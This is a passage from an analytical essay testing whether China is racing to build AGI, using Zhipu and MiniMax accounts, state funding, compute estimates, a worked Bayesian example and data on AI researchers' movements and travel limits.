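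Reassurance can reverse this. If a racing America would license H200 sales with 20% probability and a non-racing one with 50%, the licences lower the estimated probability that America is racing from 36% to about 18%. But planners who believe that selling chips is another way to contain China would consider both kinds of America equally likely to sell them, so their estimate would stay at 36%. If planners explain every American act as containment, Washington has no way to reassure them.

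### Whether the loop is running

There would be good evidence for the loop if Chinese leaders decided to put AGI first after a particular American act, and backed that decision with enough money and chips. The evidence would be stronger if they gave the American act as their reason in instructions to their own officials. Public complaints about Washington are much weaker evidence, since Beijing has reason to blame America for things it wanted to do anyway.

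The closest example by late 2026 is China's reaction to Mythos. Two sources told Reuters that Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use the model against Chinese interests. Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the cybersecurity company 360, said that China needed its own Mythos, and AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Chinese companies are trying to build one. Zhou sells security software to the government, so he has a commercial interest in saying this. But the authorities' fear is reasonable, and it could lead Beijing to put more money into frontier models.

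Even so, this is only part of the loop, because Beijing is reacting to what an American model can do and would probably have reacted the same way if no American had ever believed that China was racing. A tool for finding software weaknesses is also much narrower than AGI.

The proposed export controls are weaker evidence, but still relevant to the wider argument. Rendall and colleagues did not yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and took this as a reason to doubt that an AI race was under way. China's draft and the American order in June are small steps towards such controls. American officials might now complete the loop by citing the draft as proof that China is racing, even though the ministry left most AI technology free to export.

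Some of Beijing's actions, including its resistance to H200 sales, suggest otherwise. According to AsiaOne, the two countries set up a dialogue on advanced AI and the channel for reporting incidents in September, though the channel may not have been working by early October. They have also agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons.

Beijing was already investing heavily in chips and aiming to lead the world in AI by 2030 before Washington's first moves against Huawei in 2019, and well before the chip controls of October 2022. So American controls can't have created China's wish for its own chips or for leadership in AI, though they probably made Beijing spend more on chips and trust foreign suppliers less.

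None of these earlier decisions committed China to reaching AGI first. If Beijing would have built its own chip industry anyway, Washington risked little by provoking it over chips. Provoking it over AGI is riskier, because the Chinese government still seems undecided about whether to try to get there first.

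## Testing the belief against company filings and investment data

Racing to AGI would take a lot of money and chips, so a Chinese decision to race should show up in company accounts and investment data even if nobody announced it. But an analyst who starts with the data can make almost any number fit either side of the argument. It is safer to first write down the competing hypotheses and what each one predicts.

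Three hypotheses seem worth testing. The first is a state-led race, in which the Chinese government has made reaching AGI first a central goal and directs resources to it. The second is a diffusion strategy, in which the government mainly wants to spread AI through the economy, while some companies pursue AGI for their own reasons. The third is a concealed programme, in which the government is racing in secret and lets the visible industry carry on as before.

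| | State-led race | Diffusion strategy | Concealed programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| State money for laboratories | Large, central and tied to model capabilities | Mostly local, alongside private investors | Looks like diffusion |
| Scarce chips | Officials gather them in one or two laboratories | Many companies hold them and use a lot of them to serve customers | Looks like diffusion, but many chips are missing |
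| Laboratories' customers | Increasingly the state | Businesses and consumers, at home and abroad | Looks like diffusion |

The table leaves out two popular kinds of evidence because neither helps tell the three hypotheses apart. Under any of them, company heads would talk about AGI and China could be spending much less than the United States.

### The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now have to publish accounts. Zhipu published its 2025 results under its legal name at the time, Knowledge Atlas Technology, in *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. It published its later results as Z.AI in *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). MiniMax's figures come from its own *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), except for its 2025 research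 spending, which comes from CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings* (2026).

| | Revenue | Research and development | Research spending per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 2025 | 724 million yuan ($101 million) | 3,180 million yuan ($444 million) | $4.39 |
| Zhipu, first half of 2026 | 954 million yuan ($142 million) | 2,131 million yuan ($317 million) | $2.23 |
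| MiniMax, 2025 | $79 million | $253 million | $3.20 |
| MiniMax, first half of 2026 | $117 million | $297 million | $2.55 |

Zhipu's 2025 dollar figures use the July 2025 exchange rate. The 2026 figures are unaudited. None of this data covers DeepSeek, which its parent company still funded entirely in early 2025.

Zhipu and MiniMax both spend far more on research than they earn, and most of that spending probably goes on compute. In the first half of 2026, Zhipu paid its staff a total of 482 million yuan, including shares. Even if every employee had worked in research, pay would have made up only 23% of research spending. The same calculation gives 23% for MiniMax. Some of the rest will have gone on things like data and equipment, but MiniMax attributed the increase in its research spending mainly to cloud services for training models.

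Capital spending, which analysts often use to track investment in AI, would have been a badly misleading measure of Zhipu's. Someone who followed it alone would have concluded that the company gave up on AI in 2025 and returned to it in 2026. Zhipu's capital spending fell by 84% in 2025, from 462 million yuan to 75 million, while its research spending rose by 45%. The company had switched from leasing equipment, which counts as capital spending, to buying computing as a service, which doesn't. In the first half of 2026 its capital spending rose more than sevenfold, mainly because it had bought a company that owned a lot of property and equipment.

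Zhipu and MiniMax told investors they would put most of the money from their listings into models. In its prospectus, Zhipu set aside 70% for research on general-purpose models (China Daily, 2026). MiniMax planned to spend about 90% on research and development (Liao, 2025, *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut*). By the end of June, Zhipu had spent over 93% of the money it had set aside.

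Zhipu says openly that it wants to build AGI, which it defines as "the sum total of human intelligence" and expects to produce original knowledge comparable to the theory of relativity. It also wants each generation of its models to help train the next, and says an early form of recursive self-improvement has already emerged. American laboratories talk in similar terms, though Zhipu warned investors that AGI was at an early stage and might not be achievable.

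### Zhipu's state shareholders and customers

The best evidence for a state-led race in these documents is Zhipu's ownership. In the first seven months of 2025, Zhipu raised 3 billion yuan ($419 million) from state investors linked to Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu, Beijing and Shanghai, according to DealStreetAsia's *Zhipu AI raises $140m from Shanghai state funds ahead of IPO*. That is almost as much as it spent on research in the whole year. Shen reported in *Chinese AI unicorn Zhipu adds Beijing, Shenzhen government funds as shareholders* that a fund controlled by Shenzhen's city government has also bought a stake.

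So Zhipu is not a purely private company. But these investors are mostly city and district bodies, such as Chengdu's high-tech zone, which Caixin's *China's Zhipu AI Secures $140 Million Investment From Shanghai State Funds* (2025) lists. Chinese cities compete to attract promising companies, and a stake in a famous AI start-up might bring jobs and a profit. A national government in a hurry could have made one large investment itself and attached conditions about what Zhipu should build. It might also have asked the cities to invest, in which case their separate investments would be weak evidence of who made the decision.

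It's harder to find out how much of Zhipu governments own altogether. A table the company published in July 2026 shows its founders and their partners holding about 30% of the shares and groups the rest under "other shareholders", which includes local governments, technology companies and ordinary investors. Press reports don't always match the accounts. DIGITIMES reported that Zhipu raised over 16 billion yuan before its listing, but the accounts value investors' redeemable shares at only 10 billion at the end of 2025, even including earlier increases in value. Some investors may have held other kinds of share, though probably not enough to explain the difference.

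Zhipu's customer figures point towards diffusion. No customer provided more than 10% of its revenue in 2025, whereas one had provided 19% in 2024. The share of revenue from installing models on customers' own machines, a service Zhipu still offers to large enterprises and public institutions, fell from 74% in 2025 to 13% in the first half of 2026 because sales of its models over the internet grew so quickly. If the state were becoming Zhipu's main customer, one would expect the opposite. The accounts can't rule that out, though, since a hundred government offices that each bought a little would not show up as a large customer.

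MiniMax depends even less on the Chinese state. It earned 61% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first half of 2026, down from about 73% in 2025, and sells a video generator and other consumer products. A government that was racing to AGI and short of chips would probably not want one of its best laboratories to use them to generate videos for foreign customers. The government might accept this if the sales paid for research, but MiniMax's gross profit for the half-year was $21 million, about 7% of its research spending.

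### Large companies, state funds and official records

An analyst would also want to look at several sources that cover more of the industry. Each leaves out something important.

| Source | What it can show | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending of Alibaba and Tencent | How fast the largest companies are building data centres | How much is for AI, how much of that is for training, and any computing they rent |
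| State funds | Which industries officials want to support | How much money reaches laboratories, and when |
| Procurement notices | What public bodies buy, and often the price | Classified purchases, and what the buyer later does with a general-purpose chip |
| Regulatory registrations | Which AI services companies offer to the public | Models that a laboratory uses only internally, and the compute behind any model |

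In early 2025 Alibaba promised to spend more than 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. According to ChinaTalk, this was more than the company's capital spending in the previous decade. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, linked the investment to AGI, but the same data centres can serve online shops and other cloud customers. Tencent's spending is just as hard to interpret, because a company that runs games, payments and China's main messaging service needs a lot of servers anyway.

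Adding Alibaba's spending to MiniMax's would count some of the same chips twice, because Alibaba counts the servers as capital spending and MiniMax counts the rent as research. An Alibaba affiliate owned 13.66% of MiniMax in December 2025, and MiniMax's purchases from Alibaba's cloud business grew from $40,000 in 2022 to $58.4 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to Tiger Brokers' *Another AI Unicorn Rushes for Hong Kong IPO*.

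State funds can sound much more impressive than they are. In January 2025 the Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support for AI over five years. This was to include loans, bonds, insurance, leasing and investments, and some could go to makers of robots, drones and new materials. The bank's chairman called large models a pillar of national security, and computing centres were a priority, so some of the money may well help laboratories. The AI "mega-project" in the State Council's 2017 plan eventually received about $300 million, according to ChinaTalk's sceptic, and officials divided it among dozens of small research projects.

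Procurement notices are more useful for spotting particular military or government uses, as CSET's study of Chinese army contracts from 2020 showed. Companies had registered 346 generative AI services by March 2025, which suggests a crowded consumer market and fits a focus on diffusion. But the list would not include an AGI project that stayed inside a laboratory.

### Chinese and American spending

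The totals below cover different things and should not be added together.

| Spending | Amount | Period | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu and MiniMax | $614 million | First half of 2026 | All research and development |
| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan, or about $17.5 billion a year | Three years from early 2025 | Promised cloud and AI infrastructure |
| Bank of China | 1 trillion yuan, or about $28 billion a year | Five years from January 2025 | Loans, investments and other support for many industries |
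| Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | Up to about $740 billion | 2026 | Planned capital spending of all kinds, worldwide |

Early in 2026, Brookings put the four American companies' planned spending at $650 billion. The higher figure is the sum of the plans Fortune reported in October in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*.

Amazon planned to spend $220 billion, more than 12 times Alibaba's yearly average. Some of that will go on warehouses, and Alibaba may have raised its spending since it made the promise, but neither is likely to close the gap. Together, the four companies would spend the equivalent of Zhipu and MiniMax's half-year research budgets in about seven hours. That comparison is a little unfair, because the four companies buy chips, while Zhipu and MiniMax mostly rent them.

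None of the American money in the table is government money. If Chinese companies matched it, that would show that their investors believed in AI, and perhaps in AGI, but not that Beijing had decided to race.

### Estimates of compute

Spending is only an indirect measure of the compute a laboratory has, since Chinese companies may pay more or less for compute than American ones. Researchers therefore often convert chips into "H100-equivalents". ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this means dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The measure ignores memory and software, so it tends to overstate the performance of Chinese chips.

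Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips, equivalent in computing power to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power, or at most 6% given the uncertainty in Epoch's estimates. These figures can't be used to compare China with the United States, because Nvidia sells chips around the world, and China has other chip designers and also buys, smuggles and rents American chips.

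Comparing individual sites gives a similar impression. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. Because the region has plenty of energy, Epoch attributed the gap to how few chips Huawei makes and how inefficient they are.

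Rented compute is the largest gap in these estimates. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* explains that researchers have a reasonable idea of how many chips China makes and acquires, but cloud companies don't publish how much computing they rent to Chinese customers. The US rule of November 2026 requires a licence for large rentals, so the US government should at least learn more about them.

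### Why low spending is weak evidence

China could still be racing to build AGI despite its low spending. A government can want AGI badly and still spend little on it if it can't get enough chips or its companies can't raise enough money. Low spending is therefore only weak evidence about a country's goals, though it is good evidence about its capacity. The Air Force analysts who took Soviet factory space as a sign of Soviet intentions also inferred goals from capacity, but they overestimated Soviet ambitions.

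Chips are clearly a constraint. By CFR's figures, even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still have less than half of Nvidia's output. Beijing could not close that gap quickly whatever it decided, so the size of the gap is almost no evidence of what it has decided.

Chinese AI start-ups also used to be short of capital. In early 2025 ChinaTalk's sceptic pointed out that, excluding DeepSeek, no major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, while OpenAI was worth $300 billion. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng complained that Chinese investors wanted quick profits. It was reasonable at the time for the sceptic to conclude that few people with money believed in AGI.

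That argument looks weaker now, at least for Zhipu. The company sold shares at HK$116.20 in January 2026, and by July 8 they traded at HK$1,825, which would value it at about $104 billion. Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Placing of New H Shares Under General Mandate* (2026) announced Zhipu's plan the next day to sell up to HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion) of new shares. Caixin's *Zhipu Seeks $2.2 Billion Shanghai Listing to Fuel AI Expansion* (2026) reported that it had also been planning to raise 15 billion yuan in Shanghai. ChinaTalk had listed a change in investors' behaviour among the signs that might alter its verdict. The buyers of Zhipu's shares may simply expect it to sell a lot of software, but it is no longer obvious that Chinese investors are unwilling to bet on a company that says it wants AGI.

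The July share sale also makes it possible to test what has limited Zhipu's research spending. Zhipu said it would use the money from the sale by the end of 2027. If it sold all the shares and put everything into research, it could spend about $2.7 billion a year, more than four times its current rate. If Zhipu has the money but its research spending hardly grows, a shortage of chips is probably holding it back. If spending grows that fast, the low figures of 2025 will look more like the result of a shortage of money than a lack of ambition.

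### Choices that scarcity does not dictate

A better approach is to look at decisions the Chinese government could have made differently despite the shortages. The most revealing is how it allocates its scarce chips. A country with few chips can still concentrate them in one place, and the fewer it has, the more a government that was racing would want to do so.

Half of Huawei's 2026 output would equal about 440,000 H100s. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s, which are about as fast as H100s on this measure, would match Colossus 2 as it stood in March. On paper, Beijing could have given one laboratory more compute than the American site had that spring. In practice, the cluster would have been much less useful. Epoch estimates that half of Huawei's chips this year have slow memory and suit only one stage of running a finished model, and no one has shown that Huawei's software could keep so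 many chips working together. A government in a desperate race might still have tried, but Horinger's size suggests that nobody has, at least in public.

The chips seem to be spread among many companies instead. Zhipu uses more than 100,000 domestic chips to serve its customers. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines the food-delivery company Meituan's claim that it trained a model on a cluster of 50,000 domestic chips. If the claim is true, Meituan has a cluster that the state would presumably have given to DeepSeek if it were leading the race.

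There are two good objections to this argument. First, Beijing might think that competing laboratories make faster progress than a single one. Second, American chips are also spread among rival companies, and few people would say this shows a lack of interest in AGI, although it suggests that the American government isn't running the effort.

The other objection is that domestic chips may be the wrong ones to watch. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI predicts that Chinese developers will keep training their models on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. If Beijing wanted to help one laboratory win, it might leave the Huawei chips to everyone else and send that laboratory smuggled Nvidia chips, which would not appear in published accounts.

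DeepSeek's experience is some evidence against the belief that Beijing is trying to reach AGI first. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. A government that wanted its most famous laboratory to reach AGI first would have tried to prevent that delay. But if DeepSeek couldn't have obtained enough Nvidia chips anyway, the delay was a result of scarcity and isn't evidence about Beijing's aims.

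Beijing's resistance to buying Nvidia's H200 is a clearer case, because Washington was willing to sell the chip. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest, though Washington's conditions might not have allowed that many.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule can combine several observations like these by multiplying the odds by one likelihood ratio for each observation. All the probabilities in this example are invented.

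Suppose an analyst starts with even odds between a diffusion strategy and an open, state-led race. The analyst first observes that state money for a leading laboratory comes from several cities rather than the central government. The analyst gives this a 90% chance under diffusion and a 50% chance in a race, so it is 1.8 times as likely under diffusion. The analyst then observes that scarce chips are spread among many companies, and gives this a 90% chance under diffusion and a 20% chance in a race, so it is 4.5 times as likely under diffusion.

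If the two observations are independent, the odds become 1.8 × 4.5 = 8.1 to 1 in favour of diffusion, or about 89%.

The evidence about city funding and the evidence about chip purchases probably aren't independent. A racing government that let cities choose which laboratories to fund would also tend to let companies buy their own chips, so an analyst who already knows about the cities should be less surprised to find the chips spread out. The analyst should therefore estimate the chance that a racing government would spread its chips given that it had left the funding to cities.

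| Chance that such a racing government spreads its chips | Second ratio | Final odds | Probability of diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (independent) | 4.5 | 8.1 to 1 | 89% |
| 40% | 2.25 | 4.05 to 1 | 80% |
| 90% | 1 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |

In the last row, the second observation adds nothing, because a racing government of this type would spread its chips just as often as one that wasn't racing. Similarly, analysts who list ten facts about China's decentralised AI industry as ten separate arguments may have only one or two.

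Low spending, probably the most quoted fact about Chinese AI investment, would barely change the result. If a chip shortage would keep spending low in 90% of races, and spending would be low in 95% of cases under diffusion, observing low spending raises the odds of diffusion by a factor of 1.06. In the independent case, the analyst's probability of diffusion rises from 89.0% to 89.5%.

The example also leaves out the concealed programme, which the same evidence can make more likely. Suppose the analyst starts with 45% on diffusion, 45% on an open race and 10% on a concealed programme, and expects the visible industry to look the same under a concealed programme as under diffusion. If the observations are independent, diffusion rises to 74% and the open race falls to 9%. The concealed programme rises to 17%, because the evidence counts only against an open race.

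Company filings can't lower that number, since a secret laboratory wouldn't list its shares in Hong Kong. An analyst would have to look for chips that someone made or imported but no known company is using. Current estimates are too rough to reveal a small programme. A hidden cluster the size of Meituan's would use about 3% of Huawei's 2026 production, well within Epoch's margin of error. A cluster of 440,000 H100-equivalents, half of Huawei's production, would be much easier to detect.

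## Testing the belief against talent flows

It is easier to keep a laboratory out of published accounts than to hide its staff. Leading AI researchers have students, co-authors and publication records, so other people notice when they change jobs or fall silent. Their movements therefore help test whether China is running a state-led race, pursuing a diffusion strategy or concealing a programme. They are especially useful for testing the last possibility, which company filings can't rule out.

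A central state programme to reach AGI would probably gather the best people in a few institutions, restrict their travel and let them publish less. China did this in the "two bombs, one satellite" campaign, which produced its first nuclear weapons, missiles and satellite. Xi still talks about that kind of mobilisation, but ChinaTalk found in early 2025 that he had not turned the idea into a push for AGI. Under a diffusion strategy, researchers would probably be spread among competing companies, with many of them working on applications and publishing when it suits their employers. As with chips, the distribution of researchers is better evidence of the government's aims than their number.

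### Georgy Flerov and the missing papers

The best-known inference from scientific silence dates from the Second World War. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, noticed that recent foreign journals no longer carried articles on nuclear physics. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin, urging him to start building a Soviet bomb, according to Scientific Russia's popular account, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*.

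Flerov was right. The journal Physical Review, for example, held back papers on the discovery of plutonium until after the war (APS News, 2024). But his letter probably mattered less than the popular story suggests. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American projects shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that its reports led the Kremlin to take more interest in Soviet nuclear scientists. Even in the popular account, the army recalled Flerov from the front only after spies had confirmed his suspicion.

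Flerov's inference was good because he knew what should have been in the journals. Physicists had published a lot about fission in 1939 and 1940, and his own discovery should have drawn replies. Igor Golovin, a supporter of the Soviet project, later said in a passage quoted by JF Ptak Science Books that the lack of American response had helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. The whole subject had also gone quiet at once, which is much stronger evidence than silence from one laboratory.

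However, the silence began with physicists, not a government order. Leo Szilard had been pressing his colleagues to keep fission work secret since 1939, and Enrico Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" Silence can show that people want to hide something, but not whether a government told them to.

This is a serious problem in AI because companies keep secrets from each other. The Economist noted in March 2026 that America's best researchers increasingly work in secretive frontier laboratories. A Chinese analyst using Flerov's method might easily conclude that Washington was running a hidden AGI project. DeepSeek ceasing to publish would be just as ambiguous. It would be more worrying if several rival Chinese laboratories went quiet within the same few months, or if well-known researchers left their jobs and nobody could trace them.

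There was little sign of this by the spring of 2026. DeepSeek's April 2026 paper on its V4 model still named its authors. A researcher from Alibaba's Qwen team led one of the top papers at the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the most prestigious AI conference, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

### Where top AI researchers study and work

Most figures on AI talent come from NeurIPS, a conference that accepts only about a fifth to a quarter of submitted papers. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) sampled authors from the 2022 conference, and its predecessor sampled authors from 2019. Both used the country of a person's first degree as a rough guide to where they came from. The Economist applied the same method to 600 papers from 2025, which had almost 4,000 authors.

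| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% | About 50% |
| Of those, still in China or back there | About a third | 58% | 68% |
| All authors at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% | 37% |
| All authors at American institutions | 59% | 42% | 32% |

China's share grew both because it trained more of the authors and because more of them stayed. If only a third had stayed in 2025, those who stayed would have made up about 17% of all authors instead of 34%.

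These figures probably overstate China's strength. Chinese academics often need papers at top conferences to be promoted, while many of the best people at American companies publish little. The Economist's other samples avoid this problem but are harder to compare. In one, 15% of 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, but the list included marketing and design staff.

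Following the same people over time gives a different picture. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) tracked the 100 Chinese-educated researchers in the 2019 sample who were at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share going to China could easily be anywhere from 6% to 17%, but the result doesn't suggest an exodus. CSET's *A U.S. Secret Weapon in A.I.* reports that through 2018 about nine in ten Chinese nationals who completed AI doctorates in America stayed for at least five years.

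Both pictures can be true because most of the researchers who had settled in America by 2019 stayed, while fewer young ones have been arriving. More of those who study abroad also now go back. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had returned to China rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025.

What the ten who went to China did there is better evidence of Beijing's aims than the total is. Two founded start-ups (one was Yang Zhilin, who started Moonshot), two took leading roles at large technology companies and five became professors at top universities. Chinese universities answer to the state, so a government could use them for a central programme, but these ten ended up in many different places. A sample of ten is also too small to rule much out.

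### American reasons for going home

Chinese researchers have returned home because of American pressure as well as Chinese recruitment. China's Qiming Plan offers salaries of more than 700,000 yuan ($100,000), research grants and help with housing. Since 2018 Chinese students in America have faced visa delays and talk of an outright ban, and prosecutors have charged Chinese researchers in high-profile cases that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% felt that the American government had racially profiled them. In 2025 Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked about researchers' ties to China.

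Business Report's *Is America losing its edge in the global talent race?*, a summary of an August 2026 New York Times article, also cites cuts to research funding. Researchers who had moved back told The Economist about good jobs and being near their families, though some still thought America was the better place for research.

Comparing AI with other subjects can help separate these causes. Sheehan and Zhuang cite studies that found a sharp rise in Chinese researchers leaving America across many disciplines. If biologists and chemists are also going home, a state AGI programme isn't needed to explain why AI researchers are. Returns that an American official cited as proof of a Chinese race to AGI might instead be a result of American policy.

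### Who built DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek is unusually easy to study because it credits so many people on its papers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up everyone credited on the company's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free research catalogue with a profile for each author. They repeated the search for the Hoover Institution in June 2026, after DeepSeek had published two more papers.

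| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| At an American institution at some point | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Authors on every paper | 31 | 31 |

Anyone credited on all seven papers was also credited on the first five, so the last row must describe the same 31 people. DeepSeek credits people who have left, so some of the 31 may now work elsewhere. But if the state had moved the core team to a secret laboratory, it would have had to leave their names on DeepSeek's papers as cover.

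Some of the career data is almost certainly wrong. It lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving back and forth between China and the United States, and one of the 31, Zhenda Xie, as spending eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and Optica, a scientific society. The education researcher Ryan Allen (2025), who used online biographies instead, reports in *DeepSeek and AI Innovation* that Liang took both his degrees at Zhejiang University and that Xie studied entirely in China. The 2025 data also lists 15 authors as then based at American institutions, including Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which seem unlikely employers for DeepSeek's engineers.

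The likely cause is that OpenAlex merged people with the same name. Pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese in the Latin alphabet, gives many different Chinese names the same spelling. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked profiles against the known papers of 900 scholars in China and as many in America and in Europe. They found that OpenAlex often attributed papers to the wrong person. For example, a profile for "Zhang, Zhiguo" probably combined the work of three people. OpenAlex's *When affiliation errors become a research security problem* also warns that an author's profile can include other people's work.

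OpenAlex sometimes merges people who share a name into one profile, which makes them look more international than they are. If a fifth (an invented figure) of the DeepSeek authors who never left China had a namesake's foreign job in their profile, the true share who never left would be about 67%, not 54%. Zegart and Johnston found that the authors with American ties were the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each, but that may partly be because merged profiles combine several people's citations. OpenAlex also makes the opposite mistake, splitting one person's work between profiles, which can hide time spent abroad.

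Ryan Allen's method is more reliable for each person but covers far fewer people. He chose 31 people, mainly core contributors, and found where 22 of them had studied. All the core contributors to R1 he could trace had earned their degrees in China, and The Economist found the same. Two people who worked on another model had doctorates from universities in Australia and Texas.

All this is good evidence that China can train frontier researchers at home, but it doesn't show whether they are building AGI for the state or chatbots for a company. Their ties to state institutions don't show this either. In the 2025 data, 53 authors had links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but its network includes 153 affiliated institutions. A few came from universities with close military ties, such as Beihang, but these universities are also among China's best engineering schools.

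Many DeepSeek employees had public profiles, and several discussed AI on social media. DeepSeek recruited at university events and supposedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million. This suggests the company was competing for staff, at least in early 2025.

### Limits on foreign travel

The best evidence from talent flows for a state-led race is more recent. According to *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (吳, 2026), Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad. On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. This was not a blanket ban, but officials planned to extend the requirement to more people.

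정 (2026) points out in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* that China has long restricted foreign travel by nuclear scientists, key university researchers and managers of state companies. Extending these limits to private companies suggests that Beijing now sees their key staff as strategic assets. Reports of this extension rely on anonymous sources, and the many articles repeating them do not independently confirm them.

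Since September 15, a public rule from China's State Council has also allowed exit bans on people who break technology export rules and endanger "industrial or technological security". In the New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), political scientist Chong Ja Ian said only actual cases would show outsiders how broadly Beijing applies the rules.

Beijing might want to control travel for at least three reasons. The official one is secrecy, since an engineer abroad might reveal technical knowledge. The second is fear of detention. Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer at Washington's request in 2018, and Chinese officials might reasonably worry that the same could happen to the head of an AI company. The third is to keep talent from leaving. InternetUA, a Ukrainian site, summarises Bloomberg as saying that Meta's purchase of Manus had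 increased officials' fear of losing talent and technology.

Extending the restrictions to families fits best with the goal of keeping talent in China. A founder's children are unlikely to know how to train a model, but the founder is much less likely to stay abroad if the children are still in China. 吳 mentions speculation that Beijing wants to stop whole families from fleeing. Officials reportedly say that relatives could also leak technology, which is possible. A foreign government might also detain a relative to pressure an executive.

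A government racing to AGI would want to keep its researchers for any of these reasons, but so would one that just didn't want to lose valuable companies. Either motive could explain why chip executives are included. Suppose that such limits are 90% likely in a state-led race and 60% likely under a diffusion strategy. Someone who had put the chance of a race at 20% and diffusion at 80% should then raise the chance of a race to about 27%.

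The limits may also backfire if ambitious researchers leave early in their careers, before anyone puts them on a list. And the limits will make future talent data harder to interpret, because a rising share of researchers staying in China might mean that fewer are allowed to leave.

### What the indicators show by late 2026

Only the travel limits suggest a state-led race. The other indicators suggest diffusion, but they overlap, because researchers who stay at competing companies will also tend to keep publishing.

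A concealed programme remains possible. Removing famous researchers would attract attention, but a programme could hire new graduates, whom few outsiders would miss. Almost half of China's active AI researchers are students, and DeepSeek has shown how much a team trained mostly in China can do. Such a programme would still need some experienced leaders, so watching a few hundred well-known people closely makes more sense than counting everyone.

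| Indicator | State-led race | Diffusion strategy | Concealed programme | Observed by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where leading researchers work | One or two laboratories | Many companies and universities | Mostly spread out, but some disappear | Spread out, with no known wave of disappearances |
| Publications | Rival laboratories go quiet together | Continue, with some commercial secrecy | Continue, except from those who have joined | DeepSeek still named its authors in April |
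| Foreign travel | Strict limits | Few limits, except at valuable companies | Strict limits for members | Approval required for some AI and chip staff and their families |
| Where returnees go | State laboratories | Start-ups, large companies and universities | Some have no visible employer | Mostly companies and universities, in a sample of ten |
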